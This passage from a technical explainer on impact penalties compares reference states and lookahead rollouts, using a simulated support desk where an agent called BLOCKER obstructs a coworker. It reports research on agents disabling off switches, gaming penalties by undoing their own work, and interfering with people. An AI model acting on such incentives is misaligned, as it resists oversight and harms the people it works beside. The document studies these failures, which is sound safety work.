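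3. An agent that follows the default policy is always in the reference state. For that agent $s_T = s'_T$, and the task is worth exactly $\gamma^{N_i(s'_T)}$.
4. So at every step and for every future task, the default policy earns at least as much as any other policy. Adding up over tasks and steps, with the same positive weights for both policies, gives $W_\pi(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$.

The proof holds for deterministic worlds, in which the same actions always have the same results. In these worlds, the future-task reward also creates the same incentives as the discounted version of relative reachability. A more careful definition is needed for worlds with chance events.

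The result shows that interference can't lower the penalty, but the penalty may be the same with or without it. For example, undiscounted relative reachability penalizes only permanent losses. If BLOCKER could still delete the drafts, correct the address and restore both settings, it has lost no options compared with the do-nothing run, and its penalty is 0 instead of 7. The penalty then gives it no reason to prefer either obstructing Dana or not, so if locking order B happened to speed up the refund, the task reward would favor obstruction.

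### The 2020 experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in small grid worlds, using the same kind of table-based learning as in their earlier study. In their new version of the Sushi world, taking the dish off the belt requires a longer route. In the Box world, the agent can push a box into a corner permanently. For each agent, they chose the largest weight on the auxiliary reward that still let the agent do its task.

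Some agents received the exact future-task reward. Others received an estimate from a small neural network, because the exact method ran out of memory in the largest test world. The table shows averages per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training, with 10 random seeds for the agents with the exact reward and 50 for the others.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi: interference | Box: side effects |
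|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Future tasks, no reference, exact | 1 | 0 |
| Future tasks, do-nothing reference, exact | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, no reference, learned | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Future tasks, do-nothing reference, learned | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Without a reference, the exact agent went out of its way to take the person's food in every episode, but it never did so with the do-nothing reference. The learned version reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05, so the approximation kept most of the benefit. The reference also didn't weaken the protection against side effects, at least in worlds where nothing moves unless the agent moves it.

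These agents estimated the do-nothing run from their own experience of idling, without forking the simulator. In states where they had never idled, they assumed that nothing would change if they did. An exact model gave similar results. This is encouraging for environments that can't be copied, though the assumption may not suit an office, where more things change on their own than in a room with one conveyor belt.

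The Sushi result is good evidence that the reference removes the reward for interfering. It is weaker evidence that the reference would deter an agent that had another reason to interfere, because interfering also wastes steps in this version, and an agent with no auxiliary reward left the dish alone too. The experiments are from 2020 and very small, and their agents have little in common with a language model at a support desk.

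### A default is not an ideal

In a discussion of the 2020 post, a reader asked whether the method should treat good defaults differently from bad ones. Vika replied that the do-nothing baseline indicates "what happens by default", not what should happen. It is used to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. If someone dies while an AI sits undeployed, the death isn't part of the AI's impact. Specifying what should happen would take human judgment about each particular environment, and impact penalties are meant to work without that.

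*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also distinguishes a reference point for measuring impact from a standard for judging performance. Its example of a performance standard is Kosoy's 2021 proposal to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human.

The difference shows up when the default outcome is bad. Suppose a mistake in the clean-up job's settings means that it will also delete a customer's complaint. The complaint is deleted in the do-nothing run, so an agent that moves it to safety loses a point under the plain count, while an agent that lets it be deleted loses nothing. It is correct not to penalize the agent for a deletion it didn't cause, but this penalty also discourages the agent from preventing the deletion.

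A measure that ignores gains, like relative reachability, wouldn't penalize the rescue, since saving the complaint leaves every option open. For the same reason, it wouldn't penalize BLOCKER for keeping the four expired drafts. To treat the two cases differently, the penalty would have to depend on the fact that people want the complaint but not the drafts, and no choice of reference state provides that information.

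### Undoing the task after the reward

The do-nothing reference can lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for, a flaw called *offsetting* that the starting state doesn't share in the same form. In the 2018 study, Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt and gave the agent 50 points for taking it off before it fell and broke. In the do-nothing run the vase breaks, so an intact vase is a deviation, and the agent keeps losing points for it until the episode ends. Agents with discounted relative reachability learned to take the vase off the belt, collect the 50 points and put it back, and scored 0 for performance. All the variants of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalize gains as well as losses did the same. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided offsetting when it counted only losses, because taking a vase off the belt is reversible and so incurs no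 penalty.

The support desk avoids the problem only because the count leaves out order A. Suppose the count included that record and deducted 1 point for each step that the refund stood, and the agent earned 20 points when it made the refund. An agent that makes the refund at step 1 of ten and leaves it alone ends with 10 points, while one that cancels it at step 2 ends with 19. Krakovna and colleagues suggest in the 2020 paper that the designer should reward every state in which the task remains done. If the agent instead earns 2 points for each step that the refund stands, it still ends with 10 points if it leaves the refund alone, but with only 1 if it cancels. Office tests that score the final database, as τ-bench does, solve part of the problem. An agent that cancelled the refund would fail the test, but one penalized for each step that the refund stood would still gain by delaying it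 until the last step.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this remedy. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that comes with the finished task. Some tasks, like keeping a queue short, have no finished state to reward. And an agent that earns points for as long as the task stays done has a reason to avoid being switched off. The designer would welcome some undoing, such as BLOCKER switching the clean-up job back on. But late reversals can themselves be harmful, and Naiff and Goel point out that other people may have made decisions based on the change by then. For example, a customer may have already spent the refund.

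An agent can reduce its total penalty by offsetting an action's effects, because the penalty for that action otherwise recurs at every later step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects the whole-episode reference in favour of a comparison that restarts at each step, so that each action is penalized only once.

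## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step

A reference state that restarts at each step leaves the agent's past alone. It shows the desk as it would look if the agent had skipped only its latest action:

$$s'_{t+1} = I(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state just before the action, including all the agent's earlier changes, and $I$ again advances the simulator by one step while the agent does nothing. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced this *stepwise do-nothing reference* as the stepwise inaction baseline. To compute it, the designer copies the simulator before every action, runs the copy for one step without the action, and compares the resulting state with the one the action produces.

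Background changes cancel out because they happen in both versions of the step. At step 3, the clean-up job deletes the four drafts whether or not the agent acts, so the drafts are missing from both states and CLEAN loses nothing.

An idle agent always ends up in the reference state, so this penalty, like the whole-episode version, passes the test for interference. Unlike that version, it depends only on the latest state and action, as standard reinforcement learning requires.

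### Why undoing the task stops paying

With the stepwise reference, an agent that rescues the vase from the conveyor belt can lose points only for the rescue itself. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase off the belt, so the actual state and the reference state match again. Putting the vase back would be a new change with a new penalty.

On the support desk, suppose again that the count includes order A and that the refund earns 20 points. An agent that makes the refund and leaves it alone now ends with 19 points, and one that cancels it a step later ends with 18. With the whole-episode reference and a deduction at every step, the scores were 10 and 19.

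Krakovna and colleagues (2018) found that every penalty they combined with the stepwise reference did well in the vase world. An agent with no penalty already scored 0.98 there, so the result shows only that these penalties did not introduce offsetting.

### The attainable-utility penalty

Turner and colleagues built the stepwise comparison into attainable utility, their measure of how well the agent could do on a set of auxiliary goals. The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

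$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the do-nothing action. The value $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued goal $i$ as well as possible.

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by a scaling term, the total the agent could earn on all the goals after doing nothing:

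$$\text{scale}(s) = \sum_{i} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

The agent's reward is then the task reward minus $\lambda \cdot \text{penalty}/\text{scale}$, where λ plays the same role as β. This scaling term requires positive auxiliary rewards. If those rewards aren't positive, the designer can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action.

Suppose the designer of the support agent that could give itself administrator rights has chosen three goals. The agent could earn 40, 50 and 10 on them after doing nothing, and 40, 65 and 25 after taking the rights. The penalty is 0 + 15 + 15 = 30 and the scale is 100, so at λ = 0.67 the agent loses about 0.2 points. If all the auxiliary rewards were ten times larger, it would lose the same amount, because the scale would also be ten times larger.

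The scaling also gives λ an upper limit in worlds where reaching the goal ends the episode. Once the episode ends, the agent can earn nothing on any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equals the scale and the deduction is λ. If the goal is worth 1 point, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes the task.

Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random, usually 30 at a time, and found that five were enough. Their explanation is that very different goals often depend on the same things. Breaking a machine, for example, hinders every goal that requires it.

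### What a one-step comparison misses

The stepwise reference removes offsetting because it includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions. For the same reason, it hides harm that takes time to appear. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is still intact, so the penalty is small. When the vase reaches the ground, it would break whether or not the agent acted at that step, so the reference state also contains a broken vase.

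BLOCKER benefits in the same way. When it pauses the clean-up job at step 1, only the job's setting differs from the reference. At step 3 the job doesn't run, but it doesn't run in the copy either, because the copy starts from a desk where the job is already paused.

The attainable-utility measure doesn't solve the problem by including future reward. $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is calculated as if the agent idles for one step and then pursues goal $i$ with full effort. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that will be switched off unless it disables the off switch within two steps, and a single auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it could still disable the switch at the second, so idling hardly lowers the reward it can get. They calculate a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch at once. Comparing disabling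 the switch with actual shutdown would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 they used in their experiments.

### Lookahead rollouts

The remedy is a *lookahead rollout*, or inaction rollout, which continues both versions of the step into the future.

1. Fork the simulator just before the action.
2. Take the action in one copy and do nothing in the other.
3. Let the agent do nothing in both copies for another $k$ steps, while everyone else carries on.
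4. Apply the deviation measure to the two resulting states.

With the plain count and β = 1, BLOCKER's penalties add up as follows.

| BLOCKER's episode | Without lookahead | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: pauses the clean-up job | 1 (setting) | 5 (setting, four drafts) |
| Step 2: locks order B | 1 (lock) | 2 (lock, address) |
| Step 3: job fails to run | 0 | 0 |
| Step 4: Dana can't save | 0 | 0 |
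| Total | 2 | 7 |

CLEAN loses 0 by either method, and CARELESS and OVERWRITER each lose 1. Even without lookahead, BLOCKER scores worst, and the penalty gives it no reason to obstruct Dana or the job. But without lookahead, the penalty may be too small to prevent obstruction. If pausing the job and locking the order sped up the refund enough to earn 4 extra points, BLOCKER would come out ahead with a penalty of 2 and behind with a penalty of 7.

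The lookahead has to be long enough to include delayed effects. Both of BLOCKER's delayed effects appear two steps after their causes, so $k = 2$ reveals them and $k = 1$ gives the same total as no lookahead. Naiff and Goel consider choosing the lookahead's length one of the method's main difficulties. In an office, for example, a change made in the morning may affect a job that runs at midnight.

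Turner and colleagues compare the two copies at a single later time. This is simple, but it misses effects that begin after that time, as well as temporary effects that are over by then. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all later times:

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(I^k(s)\big)$$

$V_x(s)$ is the value of state $s$ for one item $x$ on the measure's list, such as how reachable state $x$ is or how much reward the agent could get for goal $x$. $I^k(s)$ is the state reached from $s$ after $k$ idle steps. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. For each item, the penalty compares the average for the actual state with the average for the reference state.

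In a deterministic world, a program can compute the average without simulating an endless future, because the average for one state follows from the average for the next:

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V_x(s) + \gamma\, RV_x\big(I(s)\big)$$

A misplaced bracket in the published version also multiplies the last term by $1-\gamma$, which doesn't match the sum. If nothing moves on its own, $I(s) = s$ and the average is $V_x(s)$, so lookahead makes no difference.

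The average gives less weight to later effects in the support desk's records. A change that appears after two steps and then lasts has a weight of $\gamma^2$. At γ = 0.9, the penalty is 1 + 4 × 0.81 = 4.24 for pausing the job and 1.81 for locking the order, for a total of 6.05. At γ = 0.99, the total is 6.90.

The recursion is practical when the program can store a value for every state, as it can in a small grid world. An office has far too many states for this, so the designer would have to simulate a limited number of steps forward. To leave out no more than 1% of the weight, the simulation must run for 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps at γ = 0.99.

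### An agent that can't finish what it started

In a lookahead rollout, the agent takes one action and then never acts again. Lindner and colleagues object that this is a bad way to judge any action that makes sense only as part of a series. They give the example of an agent that jumps but, in the rollout, can't prepare for its landing.

Such series are common in office work. Suppose an agent locks order B at step 1 to check it undisturbed, then removes the lock at step 2, well before Dana needs the order. In the rollout for step 1, the lock stays on and Dana can't save her correction, so the agent loses 2 points for locking the order. It loses another 2 for removing the lock, because the reference for step 2 is a desk where the order stays locked. The agent loses a total of 4 points, although the desk ends up exactly as CLEAN would leave it. A single comparison with the whole-episode reference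 at the end would give a penalty of 0.

Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the agent follow its current policy in the rollout after the action, while the reference copy stays idle. Locking the order would then add no penalty, since the rollout would include the unlocking. But the two copies would also differ by everything else the agent plans to do, so the agent could be penalized for the same planned change at several steps in a row. The penalty would also change whenever the policy changed during training.

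### The five-world experiment

Turner and colleagues tested the parts of their method by changing them one at a time, a design known as an *ablation study*. They used five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- **Options:** pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
- **Damage:** bumping into a person who paces back and forth.
- **Correction:** disabling an off switch. If the agent leaves the switch alone, the episode ends before it can reach the goal, so the best outcome is an unfinished task.
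- **Offset:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- **Interference:** stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. It earned 1 point for completing the task, and a hidden performance score deducted 2 points for the side effect. One agent learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes and used only the one-step comparison. Most of the others had a perfect model of the world and planned nine steps ahead. To calculate the penalty for an action, they simulated doing nothing until step 9.

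| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method: stepwise reference with lookahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Stepwise reference without lookahead, learned | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting-state reference | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Whole-episode do-nothing reference | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
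| Full method, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The starting-state agent went out of its way to stop the pallet, while the agent without a penalty left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues observed the same interference in the Sushi world, but this experiment used a different obstacle and a planning agent.

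The two do-nothing references differed in only one world, Offset. There, the agent with the whole-episode reference collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt, as did the relative-reachability agent, which used the same reference.

The agents' results in Correction differed for other reasons. An agent penalised only for losing abilities has no reason to leave the switch alone, since staying on doesn't reduce what it can do. The learned agent failed because of the delayed effect described above, as the calculation predicts. However, the comparison isn't a clean test of lookahead, because this agent also differed in learning its behaviour instead of planning it.

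The starting-state result in Correction appears to conflict with the 2018 study, in which all the starting-state penalties kept the agent from disabling the off switch. The penalty weights may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tried values of β up to 300 and kept the best, while Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67. Turner and colleagues report that their starting-state agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. With λ that high, an agent would also leave tasks unfinished in the other worlds where reaching the goal ends the episode.

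Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise reference and counted gains as well as losses. The 2018 study by Krakovna and colleagues supports part of this, since relative reachability with the stepwise reference did well in the Sushi, vase and box worlds. They had no such result for the off-switch world, because their recursion assumes a deterministic environment and that world isn't deterministic.

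The study is good evidence of which incentives each design creates. It is weaker evidence of how often a capable agent would act on them in a large world, since each grid world tests only one incentive and the outcome is either pass or fail.

### Who arranges the world

Turner and colleagues also interpret each reference state as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people's purposes. Using the starting state assumes that someone arranged everything before the agent arrived. Using the whole-episode reference assumes that processes already under way at the start will make the world suit those purposes, so their undisturbed outcome is the standard. Using the stepwise reference assumes that those processes keep changing the world to suit people's purposes in response to what the agent does.

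The last assumption is the most natural for an office, where coworkers adjust to one another all day. In the previous section, CLEAN lost 3 points for answering a customer promptly, because in the idle world the customer sent two reminders and a complaint. The one-step comparison removes this deduction. Once the customer has the refund, idling for one step doesn't lead to a reminder, so the customer's silence counts as normal.

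Lookahead restores the deduction. If the rollout continues long enough after the refund, the customer in the idle copy sends all three messages, and CLEAN loses 3 points for preventing them. So a designer can't use the same window to fully exempt other people's responses and fully protect against delayed effects. A longer window attributes more of other people's behavior to the agent, including their sensible reactions to good work.

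### The cost of looking ahead

For each action, the simulator must run one idle step to produce the reference state and then $k$ further steps in each of the two copies. An episode of $T$ actions therefore needs $T(2k+1)$ extra steps, compared with $T$ for a whole-episode run.

The difference matters most when language models simulate the other people. Suppose an episode has 50 actions, the lookahead is 20 steps, and each of ten simulated people needs one model call per step.

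| Reference | Extra simulator steps | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-episode run | 50 | 500 |
| Stepwise without lookahead | 50 | 500 |
| Stepwise with 20-step lookahead | 2,050 | 20,500 |

The episode itself takes 500 calls, so lookahead multiplies the total number of calls by about 42. The difference grows in training because many attempts can share one whole-episode run, while lookahead rollouts must start from wherever each attempt has led. For 64 attempts, lookahead can require 64 × 20,500 calls, or about 1.3 million, compared with 500 for the shared run.

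A deterministic simulator can avoid some of this work by saving the idle continuation after each action and extending it by a step, because it is also the start of the reference run for the next action. That reduces the 2,050 extra steps to 1,070. The designer can also skip actions that only read records, since they leave both copies identical. If only 10 of the 50 actions change anything, the lookahead takes about 4,100 calls even without reusing runs. Selective model calls like those in *WhatIf* would reduce this further.

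### Later versions of the comparison

The original experiments date from 2019. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the attainable-utility method scaled to the larger worlds of SafeLife. Krakovna and colleagues returned to the whole-episode reference in 2020 because some delayed effects go unpenalized even with lookahead. But the stepwise reference remained in use, including in the 2025 paper *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*.

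*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to an agent that can't observe the whole state of the world. The agent estimates how well each auxiliary goal is satisfied before and after its action, and the penalty is the average absolute difference between the two estimates. The formal definition also changes the do-nothing action to one that leaves the world exactly as it was, so the reference is the agent's belief before it acted.

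That works in Nayebi's single-round game, where little happens besides the agent's move and a person's reply. In a simulator with a clock, it would mean comparing each state with the one before it, so background changes would no longer cancel out. With a plain count of records, CLEAN would lose 5 points and BLOCKER 2, the same as with the starting-state reference. A designer who reuses the formula in a simulated office has to make the do-nothing action advance the simulation by one step.

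Nayebi also weights the penalty so heavily that it takes priority over the task reward. This avoids the search for a suitable β, but the agent can no longer accept side effects that its task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the comparison and replace what goes into it:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\big|$$

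Here $a_0$ is a cautious default action, which may be to do nothing, and each $q_i$ can be any numerical score, such as a smaller language model's rating of how risky an action looks. The agent scores each candidate action itself, subtracts $\lambda\Delta$, and chooses the action with the highest result. This method doesn't require a simulator or rollouts, but it reveals a delayed effect only if one of the scorers predicts it.

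Their method has no scaling term because it adjusts λ while the agent works. After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

α is the average loss the designer is willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions offset one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss is at most α, whatever situations the agent meets. The proof assumes that the default action never causes any loss and that at least one scorer distinguishes every other action from it. At a support desk where customers are waiting for replies, doing nothing wouldn't satisfy the first assumption.

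## Delayed effects, bad defaults and mixed reference states

With the stepwise reference, whatever the agent has already done becomes part of the normal world, so the agent gains nothing by putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt or by clearing up after itself. In the 2020 post, Krakovna, writing as Vika, describes a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting, because an agent sometimes has to undo its own action to prevent the harm that would follow.

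### The door and the red light

In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. With a lookahead rollout, which simulates what follows if the agent then stays idle, the agent loses points for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent can leave for the shop without a further penalty. In the whole-episode reference, the door is closed and the vase intact, so the agent loses fewer points if it closes the door.

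Vika's other example is a car on a straight road, with a reward for reaching the far end. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps its speed if the agent does nothing. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. In the rollout for accelerating, the car hits the pedestrian, so the agent is penalized for the collision at the start. By the time it reaches the light, driving on is the default and carries no penalty, while braking would probably be penalized. With the whole-episode reference, the car never sets off and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to brake.

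Stuart Armstrong commented that the penalty would need to distinguish a dead pedestrian from a pigeon that flies off the road. Vika replied that the deviation measure should make this distinction. The reference state should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and the measure should make that reason much stronger for the pedestrian.

Whether undoing an effect is useful depends on the task. Taking the vase off the belt is the goal of one task, but opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop. No reference state contains this information. Vika would use the whole-episode reference, which encourages both kinds of undoing, and protect the task's effects with a reward that continues while the task stays done.

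Lindner and colleagues, who object to that kind of reward, suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The designer would use it to identify everything that follows from the goal state, discourage the agent from undoing those effects, and let it undo the rest. On the support desk, the agent would be discouraged from reversing the change that the refund makes to the customer's bank balance, but it could release a lock it had needed along the way. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend this to tasks without a distinct goal state.

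### The lock on order B

Suppose the customer paid for orders A and B together, and the software allows the refund only while order B is locked. The agent locks order B at step 1 and makes the refund at step 2. At step 3 it can either unlock order B, in time for Dana's correction at step 4, or leave it locked, which makes her correction fail. The count again excludes order A, β is 1, and the lookahead includes step 4.

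| Reference | Lock left on | Lock removed at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise without lookahead | 1 | 2 |
| Stepwise with lookahead, all differences | 2 | 4 |
| Stepwise with lookahead, only losses | 2 | 2 |
| Whole-episode, counted once at the end | 2 | 0 |

With lookahead, locking and unlocking each carry a 2-point penalty, as in the earlier example of an agent that locks order B to check it. The agent therefore does better by leaving the order locked.

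If only losses count, removing the lock adds no penalty, but it doesn't recover the 2 points already lost. Any small drawback to unlocking, such as an extra step of work, is then enough to make the agent leave the lock on. Removing the lock reduces the penalty only under the whole-episode reference. This is still true if the designer deducts that penalty at every step of a ten-step episode, where the agent loses 17 points if it leaves the lock on and 2 if it removes it.

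Language-model agents left to themselves don't reliably repair the damage they cause. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents whose code had failed, possibly after changing records in simulated apps. In their sample of 200 episodes, 51 agents then did something harmful, and the damage remained at the end in 49 of those cases. Nearly all the episodes came from models released before 2025 or from one small open model, so newer agents may do better.

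Some of the harm came from agents deleting too much. In three episodes, an agent emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the run, while trying to recover. A whole-episode reference includes the original cart, so it would penalize this deletion as well as the leftovers.

A designer can also make cleanup part of the task. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) divides a phone agent's task into setting up, carrying out the instruction and restoring a neutral state, and the agent must complete each phase before starting the next. With a restoring phase, unlocking order B would earn task reward, which could outweigh the stepwise penalty. But someone has to anticipate what needs restoring, and a customer who asks for a refund won't mention the lock.

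Agents often miss such unstated requirements. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests in which the user had left out some requirements. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the unstated requirements in 48.3% of cases. That figure understates how well models do on ordinary requests, because the test included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

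### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both do-nothing references work best when doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 study gives the counterexample of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the spill adds no penalty because the car would have been wrecked anyway in the do-nothing reference.

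Lindner and colleagues consider this a particular problem for the stepwise reference, which starts from a moving car at every step. But the whole-episode reference can have the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving when the episode begins.

An agent doing office work can be in a similar state halfway through a data migration. Suppose it is moving 100 customer addresses to a new database, and starting the migration schedules the old database for deletion at step 200. By step 120, the agent has moved 60 addresses. If it stops there, the other 40 will be deleted with the old database.

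With a rollout that reaches step 200, the agent loses 1 point for moving the next address correctly, because the idle copy ends up without that address. It also loses 1 point for moving it with a garbled street name, and nothing for erasing it. The penalty therefore doesn't protect the remaining addresses. It also discourages the agent from starting the migration. In the rollout for the first step, the agent never acts again and all 100 addresses disappear, so it loses 100 points for starting.

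The whole-episode reference works well in this case, provided the penalty is based on each customer's address, regardless of which database holds it. In the do-nothing run, nobody starts the migration and every address survives, so a correct move adds no penalty and an erased or garbled address adds 1 point. But if an administrator had scheduled the deletion before the agent took over, the do-nothing run would lose the remaining addresses too.

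Rohin Shah and Krakovna discussed driving in an online exchange about what people mean by impact. Shah argued that a stepwise comparison measures other drivers' impact against a road where they have all gone comatose. That road would have many accidents and a huge traffic jam, so by this measure other drivers affect you enormously just by continuing to drive. Krakovna suggested comparing with a driver who had never left the garage. Shah replied that for a person it isn't clear when that comparison should start, and that it would leave the roads permanently empty, so you would always feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 mph.

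Shah preferred to compare what the driver does with what people expected the driver to do. By that measure, normal driving has almost no impact, while falling unconscious at the wheel has a large one. Krakovna objected that expectations are subjective, hard to elicit and sometimes contradictory. Shah agreed that they would be hard to put into code, and presented the idea as an account of what people find impactful, not as a proposed penalty.

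Part of this dispute doesn't apply to an office simulator, because its episodes have definite beginnings. The simulator still needs a way to handle tasks that are unsafe to abandon halfway.

### Restarting the do-nothing run

One mixed reference state comes from a do-nothing run that restarts whenever the agent earns task reward. Vika proposes this for tasks where reward is rare and given only for real achievements, not for partial progress. The agent has a reason to undo temporary changes before it earns the reward. Once it does, the finished task becomes part of the reference state, so the agent no longer gains by undoing it. The designer still needs a lookahead rollout at each restart and at the end of the episode to catch effects that haven't appeared yet.

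This solves the door example, because the reward comes at the shop and the agent has to close the door before then. It also solves the vase example. It fails on the support desk if the reward comes with the refund at step 2, because order B is still locked then and the new do-nothing run starts with the lock on. The agent loses 2 points at the restart and would lose another 2 for removing the lock, which gives the same totals as the stepwise reference. The designer could delay the reward until the agent closes the ticket, which gives the agent time to unlock the order first.

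A designer could also restart the run at fixed intervals. Naiff and Goel observe that a lookahead of a given length amounts to a whole-episode comparison that starts now and lasts that long, and suggest that this may be a desirable middle ground. With restarts every 20 steps, for example, an agent that added a lock would have a reason to remove it before the next restart. A lock still on at the restart would count as normal from then on.

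### Sampling a state, or comparing once

Two of Vika's other proposals deal with how the whole-episode reference depends on time. In one, the designer picks a single state from the do-nothing run and uses it as the reference throughout.

In an office that changes on its own, the penalty depends heavily on which state the designer chooses as the reference. If the designer picks one of the ten steps of the support desk's do-nothing run at random and calculates the penalty once at the end, CLEAN loses 1.1 points on average and BLOCKER loses 5.9. If the clean-up job instead runs at step 8 and Dana makes her correction at step 9, most of the possible reference states come from before those changes. CLEAN then loses 3.6 points on average and BLOCKER 3.4, so the penalty again rewards interference.

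The other proposal is the single penalty described earlier, calculated at the start of the episode from a run of the agent and a do-nothing run. A commenter objected that the penalty would depend on everything the agent might do. Vika answered that the designer could choose a random number of steps and simulate the agent's policy once.

This requires a complete model of the environment, which a simulator provides, whereas the other references need only a model of what happens when the agent is idle. The random length causes a different problem. If a simulation stops at step 2, order B is locked, and the result doesn't show whether the agent was about to unlock it. Running both simulations to the end of the episode fixes that, but the agent then gets a single penalty for the whole episode, with no indication of which action caused it.

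### A competent default policy

When doing nothing is dangerous, another option is to use a simple, sensible policy as the default. For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, though they note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider a policy that experts know to be safe, but warn that designing one takes time and isn't always possible. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner proposed training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen, and using it in the stepwise comparison. The penalty would then measure how far the agent departs from ordinary competent work.

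For the migration, the default could be to keep copying addresses with a standard script. The agent would then get no penalty for copying an address correctly and a 1-point penalty for erasing one.

Suppose the default for the lock is to remove any lock the agent has added and otherwise do nothing, and that both copies follow this default in the lookahead. The agent is not penalized for locking order B at step 1, because the default removes the lock in time for Dana's correction. It is also not penalized for removing the lock at step 3, since the default would do the same. If the agent leaves the lock on at step 3, Dana's correction fails and the agent loses 1 point.

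After that, however, the agent can leave the order locked for the rest of the day without losing more. At every step, the default would remove the lock on the next step, so the rollout never contains a lasting problem. If the default is competent, an agent can avoid being penalized for endlessly putting off a job, because the penalty is calculated as if the job were about to get done.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) gives each office action its own default. The defaults are to save a draft instead of sending an email, prepare a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice, and log a proposed deletion instead of deleting a database table. Before an agent acts, a program estimates the risk of the action and of its default, assuming the same policy takes over after either one. The difference counts against the agent's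 fixed risk budget.

Chen's scheme is insurance for working agents, not a training penalty, but it makes the same comparison. A contract fixes the defaults in advance, so the company running the agent can't see the charge first and then choose a default that lowers it. Drafts and approval requests are also much easier to specify than a complete policy for running a support desk. These defaults don't solve the problem of useful undoing, though. Chen's charge is never negative, so an agent that unlocks order B earns nothing for reducing the risk.

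An active default also extends the penalty beyond what the agent causes. If the default answers customers, an idle agent loses points for leaving them without a reply. A company may want that, but the penalty is then partly a standard of good work, which the designer has to get right.

### Comparing with the current state

In the same discussion, a reader asked why the penalty shouldn't compare the outcome of each action with the state just before the action, since hitting the pedestrian would surely count as a bigger change than braking. Turner liked the idea but thought it had a serious problem because it strongly encourages an agent to avoid being shut down.

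The attainable-utility measure causes this. In the earlier off-switch example, the agent's prospects are worth 250 points while it can still prevent the shutdown. If it lets the shutdown happen, they fall to zero, so the penalty is 250 before scaling. Disabling the switch leaves its prospects almost unchanged.

A plain count of records creates this incentive only if the agent's own status is one of the records. But background changes no longer cancel out, as with Nayebi's definition of the do-nothing action.

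### Agents that restrict themselves

Armstrong argues in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) that an agent may also be able to lower its penalty by limiting its own future actions. Armstrong calls an agent *time-inconsistent* if it would give up some reward now to restrict its choices later. The environment can exploit such an agent by taking reward from it and giving nothing in return.

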